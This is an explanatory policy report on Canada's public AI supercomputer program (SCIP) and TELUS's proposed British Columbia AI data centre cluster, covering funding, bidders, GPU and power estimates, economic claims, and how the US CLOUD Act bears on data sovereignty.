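SCIP offers about $890 million over seven fiscal years, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. The funding starts in fiscal year 2026–27 and ends in March 2033. It has to cover designing, building and operating the supercomputer.

The 2024 strategy had set aside $705 million, and the 2025 budget raised the total to $925.6 million. Ottawa plans to spend most of it on building the supercomputer, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026).

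ISED's *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026) set no required number of GPUs because prices were changing too fast. Brookfield's estimates for commercial data centres total about $40 million per megawatt for the building and equipment. At that rate, if the winner spent a fifth of the $890 million on operations and the rest on construction and equipment, it could build roughly 18 MW. That would be around 7,000 GPUs at the TELUS plan's average of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. The machine could be larger if partners contribute money, or smaller if chip prices rise. On these figures, the national supercomputer would be about the size of TELUS's Kamloops site and roughly an eighth the size of the full British Columbia plan.

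This would still be a very large machine for public research in Canada. Simon Fraser University's Fir system had $80 million in public funding. Hemmadi notes that none of the world's 50 fastest supercomputers was in Canada in November 2025. The United Kingdom put £225 million into Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which ranked 11th in the world when it launched in July 2025.

The federal money can pay for staff, software, power and cooling systems, and buying or leasing equipment. It can also pay for land and buildings, but only with a strong justification and approval from Parliament and the Treasury Board. Applicants bear the risk for anything they spend before ISED selects them.

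ISED's limit on "operational expenditures" could matter a lot for a machine that uses so much electricity. The limit will usually be 15 per cent, or 20 per cent in some cases, and ISED's examples of these expenditures include rent and utilities. If the limit applies to the whole federal contribution, 15 per cent would be about $134 million. A 20 MW machine running constantly would use $17.5 million of electricity a year at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so four years of power would use about half of that allowance. But ISED also lists the operation of facilities as a separate eligible cost, so the power bill may not count towards the limit. The final agreement with the winner will have to settle this.

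### The builder and the service provider

ISED divided the work into two layers, with a different organisation in charge of each. The 2026 call was only for the Infrastructure Build Layer. The winner will install the computers, storage and networks, run the data centre, make repairs and operate the software that schedules computing jobs.

The provider of the National Service Layer will support the machine's users by opening accounts, allocating computing time, running a helpdesk, teaching courses and helping researchers manage their data. The two organisations will share other responsibilities, including cybersecurity and research software. ISED wants the new machine to work with the country's existing public systems so that it does not become a separate service with its own rules.

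ISED will choose the service provider separately, and applicants had to leave the provider's costs out of their budgets, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*. This lets each organisation specialise, but both selections have to go well, because researchers will need someone to give them accounts and computing time once the supercomputer is finished.

Only non-profit organisations and post-secondary institutions incorporated in Canada could lead an application. They could bring in companies as partners, and an organisation that led one application could join others. ISED intends to choose a single winner, which may be a consortium.

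The rules for companies had become stricter since 2025, when for-profit companies could submit statements of interest to ISED in their own right, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure Program SOI Post-Submission Town Hall* (2025). ISED said the new restriction was meant to uphold SCIP's sovereignty requirements. That explanation is not entirely convincing, since a Canadian company can also be under Canadian control. The restriction does more to put a public-interest institution in charge of a machine that taxpayers will largely pay for. A company can still build, finance and maintain much of the project as a partner.

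### Location, ownership and control

The supercomputer must be in Canada, though Hemmadi reports that bidders may divide it among several sites. Canadian organisations must own the core equipment or control it by contract, so leasing is possible. They must also decide who uses it and for what. Applicants had to name whoever ultimately controls the land and buildings and disclose any foreign stake.

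ISED also wants the Canadian operator to understand the machine well enough to make its own decisions. A chip supplier can change how equipment behaves by updating its firmware, the software built into the hardware. ISED therefore asked applicants for technical experts and audit rights, including access to proprietary code under confidentiality agreements. The experts could review updates and reject any they found risky. This kind of control is more demanding than keeping the data in Canada, and it depends on whether a supplier like Nvidia will agree to give them access to its code.

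The program allows foreign chips and other components. *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), by the law firm Torys, finds that the wording of the rules leaves some room for foreign involvement. Applicants must "prioritize" keeping data in Canada, which is weaker than a strict obligation, and must "limit instances" in which a foreign party could restrict access on its own.

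Elsewhere in the guide, however, ISED asked for safeguards so that a foreign party "cannot unilaterally restrict use or access". A bidder with American chips could plausibly meet the weaker version of the requirement, but the stricter one would be harder to meet because the machine would still need the manufacturer's software updates and spare parts. How ISED applies the two versions will affect how independent the finished machine is.

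Whatever the exact standard, an application that fails the sovereignty requirements does not pass the initial screening. The form for commercial data centres, by contrast, did not require Canadian control.

### How ISED scores the bids

Applications that pass the screening are scored with advice from Canadian and foreign experts. Technical execution counts for 60 per cent of the score. The other 40 per cent covers the program's priorities, which are more computing capacity, speed, room for growth, sovereignty and governance, and economic impact.

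Torys told clients that the assessment favours alignment with national priorities, but technical criteria count for more than their 60% share of the score suggests. Of the 21 technical categories, 13 appear again under the five priorities, which make up the other 40%. Three of the priorities (capacity, speed and room for growth) consist entirely of these repeated categories, such as hardware availability and cooling. ISED did not publish a weight for each priority. If all five count equally, these three are worth 24 points out of 100, and 84 points depend on categories from the technical list. Sovereignty and economic impact would then be worth eight points each, although two of the sovereignty categories are also on the technical list.

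This scoring favours bidders that can build soon. ISED asked for proof of the power supply, such as a contract, a letter from the utility or at least the utility's feasibility study. Supply agreements or purchase orders for GPUs also help a bid. Applicants whose design did not closely resemble an existing supercomputer had to explain why it could still be built quickly. ISED's target is "significant" service within about 18 months of signing the agreement, though the rest of the capacity may come later.

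The program has no fixed requirement to match the federal money, but bidders earn points for attracting other funding, including from provinces, cities and companies. They also had to estimate what their equipment would be worth in March 2033 and explain how they would keep the machine running after the federal funding ends. GPUs lose value quickly as newer ones come out, so by then the winner may need to replace much of the system.

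### Getting time on the machine

Researchers would apply for time through the service provider, which would fit the new machine into the existing national allocation system. ISED has not set a price for researchers or said how much of the machine they would get. They use the current public network for free.

Companies would also get a share of the computing time, and bidders had to propose its size and who would qualify. A company could pay for private use under what ISED calls a "cost-recovery model", in which fees cover the cost of the service. The operator could spend the income on maintenance or new hardware. Companies could also work on joint projects with universities. The operator would keep open research, company work and sensitive data, such as health records, in separate environments to protect users from each other.

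SCIP is for industrial research and development. A startup could use the machine to train and test a model, but would probably need a commercial provider to run the finished product for customers, so TELUS would face public competition for only part of its market. That part includes the startups and university labs that TELUS was inviting to Rimouski in February 2026, some of which might prefer a public machine priced at cost.

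### The known bidders and the delay

The best-known bid comes from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia. On 26 March 2026, three weeks before applications opened, they signed an MOU to design and build a national supercomputer together (Queen's University, 2026). In June, Queen's confirmed that the two had applied to SCIP and had added the Université de Sherbrooke as a partner for linking the system with quantum computing (Queen's University, 2026).

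Their telecom partner is TELUS's rival Bell. Under the plan described in *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke to advance national supercomputing system* (The Queen's Journal), Bell would lead the design, construction, financing and maintenance of the building in Kingston. Queen's would design, build and operate the supercomputer inside it, and SFU would contribute its experience running large public systems. Bell would also help add capacity in British Columbia, according to SFU News (2026). If this bid wins, some of the new public compute could be in TELUS's home province, with Bell's support.

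The bidders say the Kingston machine would be among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers. The claim is ambitious but hard to judge without a GPU count or a named ranking. The TOP500 list would be a poor test of AI performance. A top-ten place also gets harder to reach each year as other countries build supercomputers. The United States Department of Energy, for example, plans a research machine called Solstice with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, more than ten times the estimate for SCIP.

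The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the non-profit that coordinates the existing public network, had also expressed interest by April, Hemmadi reports. It is not publicly known whether the Alliance applied. ISED does not release applicants' names, so there may be other unannounced bids.

TELUS has no publicly known part in any SCIP bid. It could not have led one under the 2026 rules, and in the only confirmed bid, Bell has the role a telecom company would likely fill. Since ISED keeps the list of bids private, TELUS could still be a partner in an unannounced bid.

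In May, ISED expected to notify the winner in the fall of 2026. On 30 October, Solomon said the announcement would come "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

The 18-month target runs from the date the winner signs a contribution agreement, the contract under which Ottawa pays. Cohere's award took about three and a half months from announcement to final agreement. If a SCIP award announced in January 2027 took as long, significant service would begin around the end of 2028. That would leave little more than four years of operation before the funding period ends, unless the government extends it. The government has no duty to pay anyone until Parliament has provided the money and both sides have signed.

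### Access to European supercomputers

Canadians may be able to use a much larger machine through the European Union's shared supercomputing program before their own is ready. Canada became the 39th country to join the program, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), at a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). ISED had cited the program in 2024 when it argued that Canada was falling behind.

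The network includes 14 supercomputers and 10 quantum computers, McLauchlan reports. It also has 19 centres that Europe calls "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to compute and help using it. They are unrelated to the TELUS sites of the same name. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. JUPITER was still among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

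Membership gives Canadians the right to apply to use the machines, which they will share with users from many other countries. This arrangement suits open research best. A hospital that must keep patient records in Canada could not send them to JUPITER, so it would still need a Canadian machine. Solomon told McLauchlan that Canada was open to adding its own supercomputer to the European network once the machine exists. Europeans might then use some of the capacity that SCIP funds, and the operator would have to reconcile this with ISED's rule that Canadian institutions decide who gets access.

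### SCIP and the data centre initiative compared

The table compares SCIP with the data centre initiative, under which the Government of Canada placed the TELUS project. SCIP's size in the table is the estimate based on Brookfield's costs.

| | SCIP | Data centre initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | A Canadian university or non-profit, or a partner whose equipment Canadian organisations control by contract | Private companies, preferably under Canadian control |
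| **Payer** | Ottawa, up to about $890 million, plus any money from partners | The companies and their investors; the call for proposals came with no federal funding |
| **Users** | Researchers, and companies doing research and development | Paying customers, for any commercial or public use |
| **Size** | One system with no set minimum, perhaps about 18 MW | Several possible projects, each planned for more than 100 MW |
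| **Legal commitment** | A binding contribution agreement, once Parliament provides the money and both sides sign | A non-binding MOU; any loan, purchase or guarantee needs a separate agreement |

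## What was announced in Vancouver on 11 May 2026

Solomon and Entwistle presented the British Columbia plan together at TELUS Garden, the company's headquarters in downtown Vancouver. The government and TELUS each published a release that day. Ottawa publicly endorsed the project but did not vouch for its size or benefits. It gave no GPU count, power figure, cost or list of sites, and it did not mention Westbank. TELUS gave totals of more than 60,000 GPUs and 150 MW, and put the project's economic value at about $9 billion.

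### How far the two sides had got

Both parties called the project "proposed", and TELUS said it was still "working together on the details of this collaboration" with Westbank and the government. But TELUS also wrote in its release that the sites "will" open on certain dates. In a legal note at the end, it warned investors that the results could be very different, partly because of regulatory decisions. Such warnings are routine, but regulatory approval was a real obstacle here because the Mount Pleasant site still needed rezoning.

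At the event, Solomon said this was the first project that the government was publicly "moving ahead and advancing", according to BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code*. Two weeks later, his office said more modestly that the government was entering discussions with TELUS, and that any federal support would have to bring "clear public value" (Phan Nay, 2026, *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?*). The two statements are compatible if "advancing" meant that Ottawa had chosen TELUS from more than 160 applicants for negotiations.

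It is unclear whether the federal government and TELUS had signed an MOU. The government did not say in its release that it had signed one with TELUS, and TELUS did not mention an MOU. But *Telus and the Feds Agree to Build a Massive AI Data Centre* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reported the same day that they had signed one. In November, Galea and Castaldo wrote that Solomon and Entwistle had said in May that there was a signed MOU. A spokesperson for Solomon told them that the MOU was a framework for exploring more compute capacity.

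The spokesperson's answer is good evidence that an MOU existed, because the minister's office explained what it was for rather than denying it. The two sides probably signed it between 15 February, when the call for proposals closed, and 11 May. Neither report gives a date, and neither party appears to have published the text.

Galea and Castaldo also reported that the terms were still not final in November, which seems odd for a signed document. TELUS and Ottawa most likely signed a short statement of intent and left the form of any federal support for later. This would fit Hemmadi's report on the day of the announcement that Ottawa was "in talks" to back the project and had disclosed no amount or terms.

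Some coverage gave the impression that public money was already available. *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026), a Canadian Press report carried by rdnewsnow, linked the initiative to a federal commitment of $2 billion over five years. That money was from the 2024 budget, and ISED had said in January that it would not go to these projects. Phan Nay made clear that TELUS had no funding agreement, but also cited $925.6 million for "large-scale, sovereign AI infrastructure", which the 2025 budget had set aside for public computing.

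### The three sites

TELUS gave Phan Nay a breakdown of GPUs and power by site, and BetaKit published nearly identical figures. The table shows TELUS's May plans for each site at full size.

| | Kamloops | M3, Mount Pleasant | 150 West Georgia, downtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | Existing TELUS data centre | Converted office building from 1977 | New 10-storey building |
| **Floor area** | 215,000 sq ft | 77,000 or 100,000 sq ft | 400,000 sq ft |
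| **GPUs** | up to 12,500 | up to 13,000 | up to 50,000 |
| **Power** | up to 25 MW | up to 26 MW | up to 100 MW |
| **Opening** | Later in 2026 | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 2029 |
| **Developer** | TELUS | Westbank | Westbank with Allied Properties |

TELUS chose Kamloops because it already had a suitable building there. Chris Madan, who heads the company's AI data centre business, explained the choice in a report by Canada's National Observer that iNFOnews republished. The site was connected to BC Hydro's grid and TELUS's fibre network, so TELUS could convert it faster than build a new one. It also had a Tier III rating, which means staff can service any part of the power or cooling system without shutting the computers down.

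BetaKit wrote that the existing centre "holds" up to 12,500 GPUs, but this must be the planned maximum, because a machine of that size would have been about 25 times as large as the one in Rimouski, which TELUS was promoting as Canada's fastest supercomputer.

**M3.** The Mount Pleasant building, at 111 East 5th Avenue, housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company, for more than a decade. Westbank had once planned to add three floors of offices on top. According to Daily Hive, it now intended to convert all the office floors and two levels of underground parking into a data centre, with a restaurant at street level. Westbank told BetaKit that the building already contained a data centre, which the project would upgrade.

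Published descriptions of M3 disagree on its size and number of storeys. Daily Hive put the finished data centre at 77,000 square feet, while BetaKit gave 100,000 for the facility. The smaller figure may exclude parts of the building that would not hold computers, but neither outlet explains how it measured. Daily Hive also counted six storeys, whereas BeBeez's *Canada’s Telus to expand Kamloops data center, lease two new sites* (2026) counted three. The higher count may come from the cancelled extension, which would have taken a three-storey building to six.

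TELUS gave the end of 2026 as the opening date, less than eight months away, though the building still needed rezoning. Hemmadi gave the fourth quarter of 2027. The later date seems more realistic, but TELUS's release is better evidence of what the company promised.

**150 West Georgia**, the downtown site, is next to BC Place stadium, on top of a steam plant that heats over 200 buildings. Creative Energy, which owns the plant, was already rebuilding it, and the underground structure would also serve as the foundation for the building above. In 2020 Westbank received approval for a 17-storey office building, but demand for offices fell after the pandemic. Daily Hive reports that the next design combined homes and a hotel with a data centre in the lower floors. By early 2026 the plan was for AI computing alone.

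This history suggests that Westbank was interested partly because a data centre tenant would give a new use to two Vancouver properties it had intended for offices, in a weak office market. The speakers in May did not dwell on this reason.

Westbank and its partners were to develop the buildings, and TELUS was to lease them and install the computers. BeBeez names one of the partners, the Canadian real estate investment trust Allied Properties, as co-developer of the downtown building. When BetaKit asked TELUS how such large facilities would fit into dense neighbourhoods, TELUS referred the question to Westbank, which answered that the sites were underused, that the project would displace no housing, and that art on the façades would make the buildings attractive.

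Madan's reasons for building in Vancouver were its technology workers and startups, its undersea cable links to Asia, and its heating networks, which could use the waste heat. The waste-heat argument depends on location, because heat is difficult to send over long distances. The other reasons are weaker, since workers and startups can use a data centre in Kamloops over a network.

### What the GPU count was based on

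The capacities of the three sites add up to 151 MW, which matches the headline total. TELUS's release gives "more than 60,000" GPUs, but the site figures add up to 75,500, about a quarter above 60,000. TELUS may have chosen a cautious figure, or it may have counted only the two Vancouver sites, which total 63,000.

The *Globe and Mail*'s chip count was therefore right for Vancouver alone, though its figure of 163 MW remains unexplained.

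The headline figures work out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, but the site figures give a different answer:

- Kamloops: 25 MW ÷ 12,500 GPUs = 2.0 kilowatts
- M3: 26 MW ÷ 13,000 GPUs = 2.0 kilowatts
- 150 West Georgia: 100 MW ÷ 50,000 GPUs = 2.0 kilowatts

Three different buildings, opening up to three years apart, would be unlikely to have exactly the same ratio of power to GPUs if engineers had designed each one around particular equipment. TELUS most likely started with the power it hoped to have at each site and allowed two kilowatts per GPU. If so, the GPU counts are rough planning figures, and the megawatts better indicate what TELUS intended to build.

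Two kilowatts per GPU is realistic for the older of the two Nvidia platforms that TELUS named. A standard Grace Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, including its CPUs and internal switches, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Adding a fifth for storage, external networking and cooling brings the total to about two kilowatts.

Vera Rubin, the newer platform, needs considerably more power per GPU. If a chip of that generation or a later one needed three kilowatts in total, the downtown site could power about 33,000 of them, and the whole 150 MW cluster 50,000. The downtown building was not due to open until 2029, so TELUS would probably have filled it with such chips. It would still have gained computing capacity, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. A target of 60,000 GPUs by 2032 is therefore a poor measure of how much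 computing Canada would get.

The ratio also affects GPU estimates for what remains of the plan. The 20 MW that TELUS now expects in Kamloops would power about 10,000 GPUs at two kilowatts each, compared with 8,000 at the headline ratio.

When TELUS announced the downtown data centre, the largest of the three, it had secured 85 MW of power, enough for about 42,500 GPUs. At full size, Kamloops and M3 would use 51 MW of that, leaving 34 MW for the downtown site, a third of what it was meant to use. A BC Hydro spokesperson told Phan Nay that any power beyond the first 85 MW was "not guaranteed" and that TELUS would have to compete for it.

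TELUS also said the cluster would be among the most powerful in the world. That was doubtful even on the company's own figures, since the planned American machine Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Entwistle's claim at the event that the sites could "run the world's most advanced AI models" is more plausible, because a few racks can run one copy of a very large model. A much smaller project could therefore have done the same.

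### What the $9 billion measures

TELUS used the $9 billion figure in two ways in the same release. Entwistle said the company was "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy", which sounds like spending. Further down, TELUS wrote that the cluster would deliver about $9 billion in "economic value to British Columbia" once it reached full scale. BetaKit and Daily Hive reported the figure as "economic activity". TELUS did not explain how it calculated the figure or over how many years the value would build up.

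These terms can describe very different amounts. Investment is what the builders spend on the project. Economic activity usually means all the sales that result, including those of suppliers and of shops where the workers spend their wages. This total counts some money more than once. If a contractor buys $1 million of steel and charges TELUS $3 million for the finished structure, total sales are $4 million. Value added, the measure behind gross domestic product, subtracts what each business buys from others, so the contractor here adds $2 million. Buying imported goods adds nothing to the local economy apart from the work of shipping and installing them.

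The Canadian Press noted that nobody had released a cost for the project, but Brookfield's estimates imply about $6 billion for 150 MW. About $4.5 billion of that would go to equipment, mostly from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. The other $1.5 billion or so would go to construction, where local companies could expect much of the work.

The $9 billion could plausibly be the cost of building the sites plus some years of operation, or a forecast of sales, which a full cluster would take a little over four years to reach at $4 an hour per GPU. Neither would mean that British Columbia's economy grew by $9 billion.

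Wages account for very little of the $9 billion total. TELUS promised more than 1,000 construction jobs and "hundreds" of permanent ones, which BetaKit reported as 525. If those 525 people earned an average of $150,000 a year, their pay would total about $79 million a year and take more than a century to reach $9 billion. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, told the National Observer that data centres usually employ few people once they are running, and that the larger gains go to whoever owns the data and technology. TELUS's numbers support his first point, since each permanent job would have required more than $11 million of investment by the estimate above.

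In *Vancouver Is Getting AI Data Centres. That's Not Good*, Enoch, Longhurst and Pettigrew (2026) of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives also objected that neither the jobs nor the $9 billion appeared as commitments in the downtown site's application to the city. It dates from 2023, well before TELUS made its promises, so it could hardly have included them. Still, residents had no means of holding anyone to the numbers. The researchers proposed a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer accepts enforceable targets for things like local hiring and noise.

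### Who would carry the risk

Solomon acknowledged the financial risk at the event. "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars," he said, adding that "we're going to take on an element of risk". He argued that Canada had to take chances on its own companies to compete.

It was not clear whom Solomon meant by "we". On 11 May the financial risk lay with TELUS, Westbank and their investors, because Ottawa had committed no money. The government would share that risk only if it later agreed to lend money, guarantee revenue or buy computing power in advance. Solomon's words suggest that he expected an agreement of this kind.

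Sean Orr, a Vancouver city councillor, thought the risk was too high. He told Daily Hive that the chips would not last five years and that the data centres, unlike pipelines, might be out of date three years after construction. Milind Kandlikar, a professor of public policy at the University of British Columbia, also warned of "stranded assets", investments that lose their value long before their owners have earned back the cost.

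Orr's argument applies more to the chips than to the buildings. A data centre's structure and power connection can serve several generations of equipment, though newer racks may need better cooling. But on Brookfield's figures, about three-quarters of the money would go on the chips, which age fastest, and TELUS planned to own them itself. Building in stages would limit the loss, but it would not protect TELUS from a fall in the rental price of the chips it already had.

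### The first reactions

Most of the early praise came from people with a stake in the project. TELUS's release included endorsements from Gillespie, whose company was the developer, and from an executive at Nvidia, the supplier. Ravi Kahlon, British Columbia's jobs minister, said the province was directing its clean electricity to where it would be most valuable. His support mattered somewhat because the province owns BC Hydro, but it did not get TELUS more electricity than the utility had already promised.

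Rahul Krishnan, who develops machine learning tools for health care at the University of Toronto, made a more independent case. He told the National Observer that strict privacy rules make it hard to move health records across borders, so researchers need computers in Canada to train and test models on them. This is a good argument for some domestic capacity, but a few thousand GPUs might be enough for that work, and Ottawa was already planning a public supercomputer for researchers.

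Politicians on the left and right objected for opposite reasons. Avi Lewis, leader of the federal New Democratic Party, called for an immediate pause on new AI data centres until there were federal rules for them, and complained that the government had allowed no "democratic debate". Emily Lowan, leader of the B.C. Greens, wanted a moratorium and called the project a "handout to TELUS". Ben Lobb, the Conservative critic for AI, thought there were too many rules already. He said data centres "don't need government involvement or tax dollars" and that Ottawa should "get out of the way".

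Lowan's use of the word "handout" was premature, because TELUS had received no federal money. Lobb also assumed more federal involvement than there was, but raised a fair question about what TELUS needed from Ottawa. TELUS had not explained this, and if customers were as eager as Entwistle said, it should have been able to finance the sites privately.

The location surprised many residents most. People responding online asked why a data centre should go beside a stadium and a transit line, where a hotel or offices would employ far more people. Enoch and colleagues asked much the same about housing. Westbank could reply that the heating networks were there and that few companies wanted new offices. Those reasons explain why the sites suited the developer, but they do not settle whether data centres were the best use of the land for the city.

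Haggart, a professor, was more concerned about whether the data centres would mainly serve Canadian companies and public institutions or foreign firms operating through Canadian partners. TELUS said it was building for Canadian businesses, researchers and governments, but in May it did not name any customers for the three sites.

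## What "sovereign" covers and what it leaves exposed

In May, Solomon said the project would keep Canadian data, intellectual property and "economic advantage on Canadian soil". TELUS could credibly offer Canadian-owned and managed sites in Canada, but it could not guarantee that a US court would never order it to hand over data. It also planned to buy nearly all its computing equipment from one American company.

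### Five kinds of control

People who call a data centre sovereign may mean any of five things:

- where the data is
- who owns the building and the computers
- who operates them, and so can log in, make repairs or shut them down
- which countries' courts can demand the data
- who supplies the chips and software

A site can be Canadian in some of these ways and foreign in others. A Microsoft data centre in Toronto keeps data in Canada but belongs to an American company. A TELUS data centre is Canadian-owned but needs American chips.

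In its call for commercial sites, ISED listed "sovereignty factors" among its criteria without defining them. The intake form was more specific. In it, ISED asked about Canadian control and data storage, any parent company, shareholders' names and percentage holdings, and operations abroad. Torys added the location of the headquarters and the size of the Canadian workforce to these factors. A full answer from TELUS would have covered its US business, but ISED did not ask whether a foreign court could demand the data.

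In May, TELUS described its infrastructure as "owned, operated, and governed entirely within Canada". On the product page for its existing service, *Sovereign AI Factory*, the company also promises "zero foreign access", which it explains as round-the-clock management and support by teams in Canada. This covers who operates the machines, but if a US court had jurisdiction over TELUS, those teams might have to retrieve the data.

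The federal government gave a clearer definition of "sovereign" on 26 November 2026, after TELUS had left Vancouver, in new rules for the AI Compute Access Fund. The fund pays a larger share of a company's bills if the company uses a "sovereign" provider, which must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and keep both its computing infrastructure and its customers' data in the country. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that an ISED spokesperson said the definition applied strictly to this subsidy. It therefore does not settle what the word means in the data centre initiative.

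TELUS would probably qualify, since Canadian telecom law already requires Canadians to own and control a carrier of its size. It would have more trouble meeting the standard in a Treasury Board paper on the government's own data. CFJC Today's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025) reports the paper's position that Ottawa keeps full legal control only if it runs a service itself or uses a provider that operates completely under Canadian jurisdiction. A company with a large US business does not obviously meet that test.

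Other federal standards differ even more. Policy Options (2026) points out that a supplier can count as Canadian under the government's "Buy Canadian" procurement framework if it has a single office in the country. Yet the Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a page for the general public, defines the term as Canada controlling its digital future "instead of relying on foreign companies, foreign systems or foreign laws". A data centre that runs on Nvidia chips could not meet that definition because it relies on a foreign company.

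### How a US court can demand data in Canada

The debate centres on a US law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to data on a server in another country, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule (Appleton, 2026, *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*).

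An order under the Act involves several steps:

1. US investigators look into a crime that US courts can try. To read emails or files, they need a judge's warrant based on probable cause, which must name specific types of data. For account details, a subpoena or similar order can be enough.
2. They identify a company that provides electronic communications or "remote computing" to the public. The legal definition of remote computing covers both storage and processing, so it very likely includes renting out GPUs.
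3. The court must have jurisdiction over that company.
4. The data must be in the company's "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.
5. The company hands over the data or challenges the order, for example because obeying would break another country's law.

Storage in Canada gives no protection by itself because the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* applies to data in a company's "possession, custody, or control." If a company's staff in Seattle can copy a file from its server in Montreal, the company controls the file. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) also treats control, rather than location, as the deciding factor.

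Canadian authorities have no part in this process. Under the older treaty system, US investigators send a request to Ottawa, where officials review it and, if necessary, ask a Canadian judge for an order, which can take months. Since 2022 the two countries have been negotiating an agreement that would let police in each country seek data directly from providers in the other. Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) warns that such an agreement would bypass Canadian courts and could violate the constitutional right to privacy. Even without an agreement, US investigators can use the Act against any company under a US court's jurisdiction.

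The main legal dispute is over which companies the Act reaches. The Justice Department maintains that the Act did not change who is subject to US jurisdiction and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. That may be right, but US jurisdiction was already broad. In a memo on European providers, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) says it covers US companies, foreign companies with a US office, and foreign companies with enough other contacts in the country.

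There is no fixed threshold for "enough." Courts look for signs that a company deliberately did business in the United States, such as advertising to American customers or signing contracts under US law. In cases under federal statutes, they can add up its contacts across the country, so a company with a little business in each of many states may qualify. The think tank ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) gives the example of Scrutinizer, a German company with no US office or employees. A US court found that it had jurisdiction over Scrutinizer because the company served American customers through its website.

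That was a trademark lawsuit over the name Scrutinizer used to sell its service, so the claim was closely connected to its American sales. A warrant for a Canadian customer's files in Canada might have no such connection to the provider's US business. The case shows how little physical presence a court may require, but not whether the same court would enforce such a warrant.

### A US cloud company and a US landlord

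A US hyperscaler's site in Canada is the simplest case, because the parent company is under US jurisdiction and usually has enough control over its Canadian subsidiary to obtain the data. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French government data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

A Canadian firm that rents from a US operator, as Cohere does at CoreWeave's site in Ontario, has a similar problem, though the firm itself may be outside US jurisdiction. A US court can order CoreWeave to hand over any customer data it controls, and how much it controls depends on the technical arrangements. If the customer encrypts its stored files and nobody else has the key, the operator can produce only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt it.

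Data is harder to keep encrypted during AI work because a GPU normally needs it in readable form. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware runs the calculation in a sealed area that the operator cannot see into. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025), a briefing from the law firm Osler, includes it among the ways to keep data out of a provider's control. A customer who used it properly on CoreWeave's machines could be better protected than one who left readable files with a Canadian operator.

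### Whether US law reaches TELUS

TELUS has a substantial US business. Its Las Vegas-based subsidiary, TELUS International (US) Corp., has more than 1,600 employees, according to Appleton. The subsidiary belongs to TELUS Digital, which handles customer service and prepares AI training data for large American technology companies. In May 2025, TELUS acquired Gerent, a US consultancy. TELUS shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. In its announcement of the British Columbia project, TELUS referred investors to its filings with the US securities regulator and invoked a US law that protects companies' forecasts from lawsuits.

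US investigators could try two routes to data in Kamloops. The first is to serve an order on the Las Vegas subsidiary, which is plainly under US jurisdiction. They would then have to show that the subsidiary controls the data. A subsidiary cannot normally tell its parent what to do, and TELUS says only teams in Canada manage its AI infrastructure. If that separation is real, it is a good defence. It would be much weaker if the subsidiary's staff could log in to the Canadian system or regularly obtained customer files from their Canadian colleagues, because US courts consider a company's practical ability to get the data.

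The other route is an order to the Canadian parent. TELUS controls the data at its own site, so the dispute would be about jurisdiction. Appleton argues that TELUS's stock listing, American investors, financing and subsidiaries could together provide enough contacts. In *Wiwa v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2000), a federal appeals court in New York held that a New York stock listing alone did not expose a foreign company to unrelated lawsuits, but it found jurisdiction because the Shell companies also had an investor relations office in the city. The Supreme Court has since made it harder to sue foreign companies over matters unconnected with their US business. TELUS therefore has a serious argument against an order for a Canadian client's files, but a court could reject it.

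Canadian lawyers differ mainly in emphasis. BLG's *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026) advises that an entity "wholly owned and managed in Canada" will generally fall outside the Act. TELUS is under Canadian management but has many American shareholders and a US subsidiary, so it does not fit that description neatly. Fekete and Salloum are generally sceptical of fears about the Act, but they warn that a Canadian provider with subsidiaries, staff or customers in another country may come under the jurisdiction of that country's courts.

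In *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2025) argues that Canada's larger telecom companies are as vulnerable to a US court order as Amazon or Google. Companies big enough to build at TELUS's scale usually do business in the United States. Smaller firms may have no US presence, but they lack the money and technical skill to compete with the hyperscalers.

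"As vulnerable" seems too strong for TELUS. Microsoft could hardly deny that US courts have jurisdiction over it, whereas TELUS could contest jurisdiction and, if the order went to its subsidiary, control of the data. But Geist is right that Canadian ownership does not settle whether a provider is exposed to US orders. *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) makes the same criticism of the November definition, under which a provider can qualify as sovereign regardless of its business in the United States.

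The table sets out the five kinds of control in each case.

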